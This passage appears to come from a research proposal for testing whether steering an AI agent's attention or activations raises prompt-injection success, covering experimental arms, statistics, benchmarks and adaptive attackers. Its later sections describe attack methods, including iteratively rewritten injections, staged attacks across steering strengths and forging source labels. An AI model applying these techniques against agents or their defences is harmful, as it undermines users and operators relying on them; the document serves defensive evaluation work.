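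Neutral filler can keep the sentence at the same distance from the end of the input in all versions. Some sessions should also put the user's message after the tool result, reversing the usual order. Position can't be matched perfectly for the system prompt, because it always comes first. A second sentence with the opposite demand, never to include a reference number, should be tested in the same positions, so that a model's tendency toward one behaviour isn't mistaken for respect for a source.

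### Seven arms

An arm is one way of running the model. Every arm gets the same prompts.

| Arm | What the software changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Nothing | Baseline |
| Trusted span | More attention to the operator's rules and the user's request | Amplification as an operator would intend it |
| Every instruction | More attention to every sentence worded as an order | Amplification that ignores the source |
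| Tool text | More attention to the whole tool result | Positive control |
| Compliance vector | A general compliance vector at every position | Amplification without any marked text |
| Random vector | A random vector of the same length at the same positions | Shows what mere disturbance does |
| Source label | More attention to principals' text, and CounterSteer's subtraction on tool text | Principal-aware steering |

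The attention arms should all use InstABoost's constant so their strengths are comparable. For the third arm, a classifier without access to the source labels picks the sentences, and the researchers fix its choices before the first run. The last arm changes two things, so an extra run with only the subtraction would show which change produced the effect.

The tool-text arm should make attacks succeed more often. If it doesn't, the set-up may be too weak to detect amplification, and finding no change in another arm would mean little. Mogford's experiment on role confusion had this problem when its control failed.

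The experiment should use several random vectors, matched to the learned vector both in length and in how much they disturb the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested vectors for seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four models. On average, the learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Because a learned vector might disturb the model more than a random one of equal length, Raj also scaled random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by as much as the learned vector did. These had almost no effect on the behaviours either. For the attention arms, the equivalent control is to boost a random stretch of text as long as the marked one.

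The compliance vector may help attackers merely by suppressing refusals, so it needs one more comparison. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Such increases tended to be larger when a vector overlapped more with the model's refusal direction, and removing the overlapping part reduced them. Testing the compliance vector with and without that part would show whether the model follows more injected commands because it is more obedient in general or only because it refuses less.

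### Five kinds of session

Each arm runs in five kinds of session:

- In sessions with no attack, the agent does ordinary tasks under the operator's rules.
- In sessions with a harmless embedded instruction, an email asks for something like the reference number, and no principal has told the agent to obey it.
- In delegated sessions, the user asks the agent to work through a colleague's to-do list, and the list arrives by email.
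- In sessions with a fixed injection, an email contains an attack written before the experiment.
- In adaptive sessions, the attacker rewrites the injection after seeing how the steered agent responds.

The harmless instructions matter because nothing about a reference number looks suspicious except where the request came from.

Researchers should score delegated sessions separately, because doing the colleague's tasks is correct in these sessions. Counting it as a successful attack would penalise steering for making the agent obey its user. Half of the colleagues' task lists should therefore include an extra item from an attacker, which the researchers would count separately from the legitimate items.

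### Two gains and a margin fixed in advance

Let $P_k$ be the share of runs in arm $k$ in which the model follows the principal's instruction, and $A_k$ the attack success rate in that arm. With arm 0 as the unsteered model, the two measures are

$$G_P = P_k - P_0, \qquad G_A = A_k - A_0$$

$G_P$ is the gain in following the principal, and $G_A$ is the gain in attack success. For harmless embedded instructions, the same subtraction gives the gain in unauthorised obedience.

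Both rates should start well away from 0% and 100%, so that a change is measurable. If the unsteered model already follows the reference-number rule 99% of the time, no method can measurably improve on that. If attacks almost never work, the effect of steering on them will be hard to see. Ma, Li and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Testers should run a small pilot to select models and instructions with starting rates of perhaps 20% to 80%.

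An arm would count as principal-aware if it passed two tests at the same strength. The 95% interval for $G_P$ must lie entirely above 5 points, and the 90% interval for $G_A$ must lie entirely below 3 points. The second test must hold for harmless embedded instructions, fixed injections and adaptive attacks alike.

The researchers have to show that any rise in attacks is smaller than the margin. Finding no statistically significant rise isn't enough, because a small experiment would miss even a large one. A 90% confidence interval works here because only its upper end matters, so the risk of wrongly passing an arm whose true rise equals the margin is 5%.

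Researchers also have to choose the margin before seeing results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports how large a change each finding of no change could have missed, which is good practice. But Kaplan acknowledges that the reference margins, including one of 5 points, were not fixed before measuring.

Choosing 3 points is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. It would allow up to 30 more successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, which might be tolerable in an agent that drafts summaries but is too many in one that pays bills.

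### How strong to steer

Any method could look good or bad at a single strength, so the experiment should test each method at several strengths. For attention, the factor $e^B$ could take the values 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For a steering vector, strength can usefully be measured as the length of the added vector divided by the usual length of the residual-stream vectors at that layer. Raj uses this ratio because the same raw strength can be a small change in one layer and a large change in another.

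Attention factors and vector lengths still have no common scale, so it is fairer to compare settings that help the principal equally. Suppose the trusted-span arm needs a factor of 4 to reach a $G_P$ of 10 points, and its $G_A$ there is −2. The every-instruction arm might need a factor of 8 to reach the same $G_P$, with a $G_A$ of 7. The operator gets the same benefit from both, but $G_A$ is 9 points higher in the second.

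After the sweep, the researchers pick one strength per arm, freeze it and test it on new cases. Raj's results show why the new cases are necessary. Raj chose the strongest setting that stayed within a limit on lost ability, measured on three general benchmarks, then checked it on fresh questions. The gains in behaviour carried over almost exactly, but the limits held up less well. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 settings passed both checks, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points. A limit of 3 points on lost benign utility therefore seems sensible here, though about a quarter of the frozen settings may still fail.

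### How many runs it takes

Suppose that attacks succeed in 20% of runs without steering and 26% with it. If each arm has $n$ independent runs, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.06 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.26 \times 0.74}{n}}$$

With 500 runs per arm, the confidence interval for the change in the attack success rate is about 1 to 11 percentage points. With 180 runs per arm, the size of Russinovich's AgentDojo test, the interval is −3 to 15 points, so the data would be consistent with anything from a slight fall in the success rate to a rise from 20% to 35%.

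Pairing can shrink the interval at no extra cost. Both arms run the same tasks with the same injections, and the analysis looks at how each case changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for any comparison of two models on the same questions, because a case that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If $b$ attacks succeed only with steering and $c$ only without it, the interval becomes

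$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If, across 180 cases, 31 attacks succeed in both arms, 16 only with steering and 5 only without, the rates are again 20% without steering and 26% with it. But the interval is now about 1 to 11 points, as narrow as with 500 unpaired runs per arm. If the successes with steering were unrelated to those without it, $b$ and $c$, the counts of attacks that succeed in only one arm, would be much larger and pairing would not narrow the interval.

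Related cases, by contrast, widen the interval. AgentDojo combines each user task with several attacker goals, so one unusual task can affect several results. Suppose each task supplies four cases, and the changes within a task have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the paired interval widens to about −1 to 13. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

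Showing that a rise is small takes more data than detecting a large one. If steering has no true effect and 4% of cases flip in each direction by chance, researchers need about 550 independent cases for an 80% chance of showing that $G_A$ is under 3 points. With the clustering above, they need over 1,000, and AgentDojo has only 629. They could add a second benchmark or accept a margin of 5 points, which would take about 380 cases even with clustering.

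Running each case several times also helps because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which cases were chosen for the test. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier results, since this changes the behaviour under study.

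Results vary between runs even without random sampling. Russinovich always had the model choose its most likely token, yet the undefended attack success rate on the same cases ranged from 43.2% to 48.9%. That 5.7-point range is almost as large as the 6-point effect in the example. The arms should therefore run interleaved on the same machine, and the unsteered arm should run twice. Any difference between those two runs should be noise. When Kaplan compared 40 models and settings with themselves in this way, 2 of the 40 intervals on one test excluded zero, as expected by chance.

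Six steered arms, four kinds of session with an embedded instruction and five strengths make 120 comparisons, and about six would look significant at the 0.05 level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. A simpler remedy is to name three main comparisons in advance, such as $G_A$ at the frozen strength in the trusted-span, every-instruction and source-label arms. Holm's method then tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/3, the next against 0.05/2 and the last against 0.05, stopping at the first that fails. All other comparisons are exploratory.

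### An attacker who adapts to the steering

Almost any defence can look good when tested only against fixed attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They kept revising each attack in response to the defended system. The revised attacks defeated Meta-SecAlign, among others, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

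Fixed test sets mislead because their attacks are few and public, so a defence can fit them closely without generalising. A real attacker who sees an attempt fail will also try something else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same gap in smaller agents, where defences with low attack success on AgentDojo's fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

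In the proposed experiment, the attacker must adapt to each arm separately, including the unsteered one, with the same number of attempts in each. If the attack were adapted to the steered model but fixed for the unsteered one, any gain from the attacker's extra effort would look like an effect of steering. The attacker should also be free to keep an old injection that works. Ma, Li and colleagues required each AutoDojo injection to differ from its starting examples, and as a result the adapted attack did worse than the fixed one against some weak defences.

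Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, built strong attacks using copies of a model saved at successive stages of its defensive training. They attacked an early, weakly defended copy first, then used each attack as the starting point for the next copy. This raised the success rate against SecAlign from near zero to as high as 96%. An auditor of a steered model wouldn't need saved copies, because lowering the steering strength produces a series of weaker versions. The auditor could develop an attack at a factor of 1.5 and adapt it in steps up to 16. Few real attackers could do this, so the result would be an upper estimate, reported separately from what an attacker with ordinary access achieves.

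The attacker in this experiment should first show that it can raise the success rate against the unsteered model, because an attack search that finds nothing proves little. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence that retrains the model, tried a published attack optimiser, but in most configurations the optimiser never had a success to learn from. The paper leaves the runs out and states that a failed search is not evidence of robustness.

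People should attack the finalists too. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together broke every scenario.

Attackers can also target the source labels. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's policy and tries to forge labels and talk users into approving requests. The most direct attack on the source-label arm may be to persuade a user to paste in the attacker's text.

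### Failures that look like safety

An agent can avoid forwarding files by doing nothing at all. In Russinovich's comparison of defences, a simple filter on the agent's tools cut attack success on gpt-oss-20b to zero, but the agent then completed only 10.9% as many ordinary tasks as before. This test should therefore include CounterSteer's capability check, and a steered arm fails if it leaves more ordinary tasks unattempted than the unsteered model does.

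Garbled output causes the same illusion. In Raj's free-text test, some answers never ended, even after Raj doubled the length limit, and all of them came from Llama 3.1 with steering. Raj excluded these answers before scoring, which was reasonable for judging tone. An agent test should keep them and count them as failures, because a model producing such output could not complete a tool call.

A short output limit can also hide successful attacks. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they act, and a benchmark's checker cannot distinguish a refusal from an attack that the limit cut off. Every arm should have the same generous limit. Each run should get one main label: task done, task done and attack done, attack done only, refusal, or unusable output. A fall in attack success would be evidence for steering only if the runs moved to "task done".

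Benign utility needs more than one measure, because a model can keep the abilities used to tune the steering and lose others. Raj's settings with a 3-point limit stayed within that limit on most of the benchmarks used to choose them, but accuracy on school maths, which Raj had not used for tuning, fell by about 10 points on average. The samples were small, and most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. Evaluators should keep at least one test of ability out of the tuning.

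### Wrong labels and changed conditions

The source-label arm depends on its labels, so the researchers should corrupt some on purpose. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time without steering, 17% with steering and a correct label, and 47% when the software has labelled the attacker's email as the user's. If a share $q$ of the emails has the wrong label, the average is

$$0.17 + 0.30\,q$$

At $q = 0.10$ this equals the unsteered rate, so steering would do more harm than good if more than one email in ten had the wrong label. An attacker who knows how to cause the labeling mistake would cause it every time, and the rate would be 47%.

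Conditions also change after a product launches, and nobody retunes the steering for each new prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. It fixes one steering strength for each method, chosen on calibration data, and then applies three gates. At the first, the average probability of the intended answer must reach 0.70 and exceed the unsteered model's by 0.15, with further conditions on accuracy and stability. At the second, accuracy on general tests may fall by at most 2 points. The third gate changes the prompt, for example by giving the model a role, relabelling the answer options or encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Under the worst of these changes, the method must keep 80% of its original score.

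In a summary of eight pairings of model and method on a refusal task, none passed the first gate and one passed the third. The Base64 results are hard to interpret because scores in all eight pairings fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, and guessing between two options gives 0.50. The models may have been unable to read the question. The benchmark's robustness score compares the steered model's performance under stress with its performance on normal prompts, so it cannot show whether the steering failed or the model could not read the question.

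The proposed experiment can reuse the frozen strength and the worst-case rule, but it should compute $G_P$ and $G_A$ against the unsteered model under the same stress. Realistic stresses for the email agent include a much longer inbox, emails in another language, tool results in JSON instead of plain text, and a reworded system prompt. FaithSteer-BENCH covers only steering vectors and multiple-choice questions, so it can screen the compliance vector but can't test attention steering or injections.

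The experiment also has to cover several models, to test whether the pattern of gains repeats in at least three model families. Each model needs its own tuning, because Raj's vectors worked best in layers 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models but in layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

A reasoning model needs testing with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then measured how often the model refused chances to expand its own resources or role. With reasoning off, its refusal rate was 30.4 percentage points lower than that of a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning on, it was 1.2 points lower, which was within the noise. Kaplan trained the model rather than steering it, but steering could have a similar effect that stays hidden until an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

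### Which benchmarks fit

Existing benchmarks can supply most of the cases:

| Benchmark | Arms it suits best | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHEval | Trusted span, every instruction | Agreeing and conflicting sources, with the conflicting words recorded | Long agent sessions |
| IH-Benchmark | Tool text, source label | Harmless and harmful instructions in tool results, with controls | Adaptive attacks |
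| ManyIH | Source label | Several ranks within one message, useful for testing wrong labels | Labels the model cannot see as text |
| AgentDojo | All | Ordinary tasks, fixed injections and some delegated tasks | Adaptive attacks |
| AutoDojo | All | Injections rewritten against each arm | Human attackers |
| INFUSE | The best two or three | Long computing tasks with planted commands | Low cost per run |
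| FaithSteer-BENCH | Compliance and random vectors | Stress tests at a frozen strength | Injections and attention steering |

None of these benchmarks puts the same sentence in system, user and tool text while keeping its position as constant as possible, so researchers would have to write those cases themselves. They should also use at least two injection benchmarks. *PIArena* (2026), which runs many defences on many benchmarks, shows that a defence that works on one often fails on another.

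### What each result would mean

The clearest evidence that amplification can respect the source would be a source-label arm that passes both margins while the every-instruction arm, at the same $G_P$, lets through clearly more attacks. If neither arm raises attack success, the model's training probably deserves the credit, and the experiment would say little about steering. Other patterns would support different answers:

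| Result | Whose instructions gain |
|---|---|
| Trusted-span arm passes both margins | The principal's, as long as the marked text contains nobody else's words |
| Every-instruction arm or compliance vector raises $G_P$ and $G_A$ together | Anyone's, if the text reads like an order |
| Trusted-span arm raises attacks only in delegated sessions | The attacker's, through the principal's own permission |
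| Compliance and random vectors raise attacks equally | Nobody's in particular, because the disturbance itself weakens the model's resistance |

Attack success in the every-instruction arm would also show which of two earlier calculations for the email agent better predicts what an agent does. The ratio rule suggests no change in attack success, while the net push towards the tool call suggests a rise.

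The delegated sessions help interpret a failed positive control. Suppose boosting the tool text doesn't make injections succeed more often. If the boost still makes the agent carry out more of the colleague's legitimate to-do items, then it works, and the model doesn't treat the injected text as authoritative. If the boost changes neither, it is probably too weak or applied in the wrong layers.

Some results would be inconclusive. If the interval for $G_A$ ran from 1 to 11 points, attacks would almost certainly have increased, but the true increase could be above or below the 3-point margin. The arm would not qualify as principal-aware, and only more cases could show how large the increase is.
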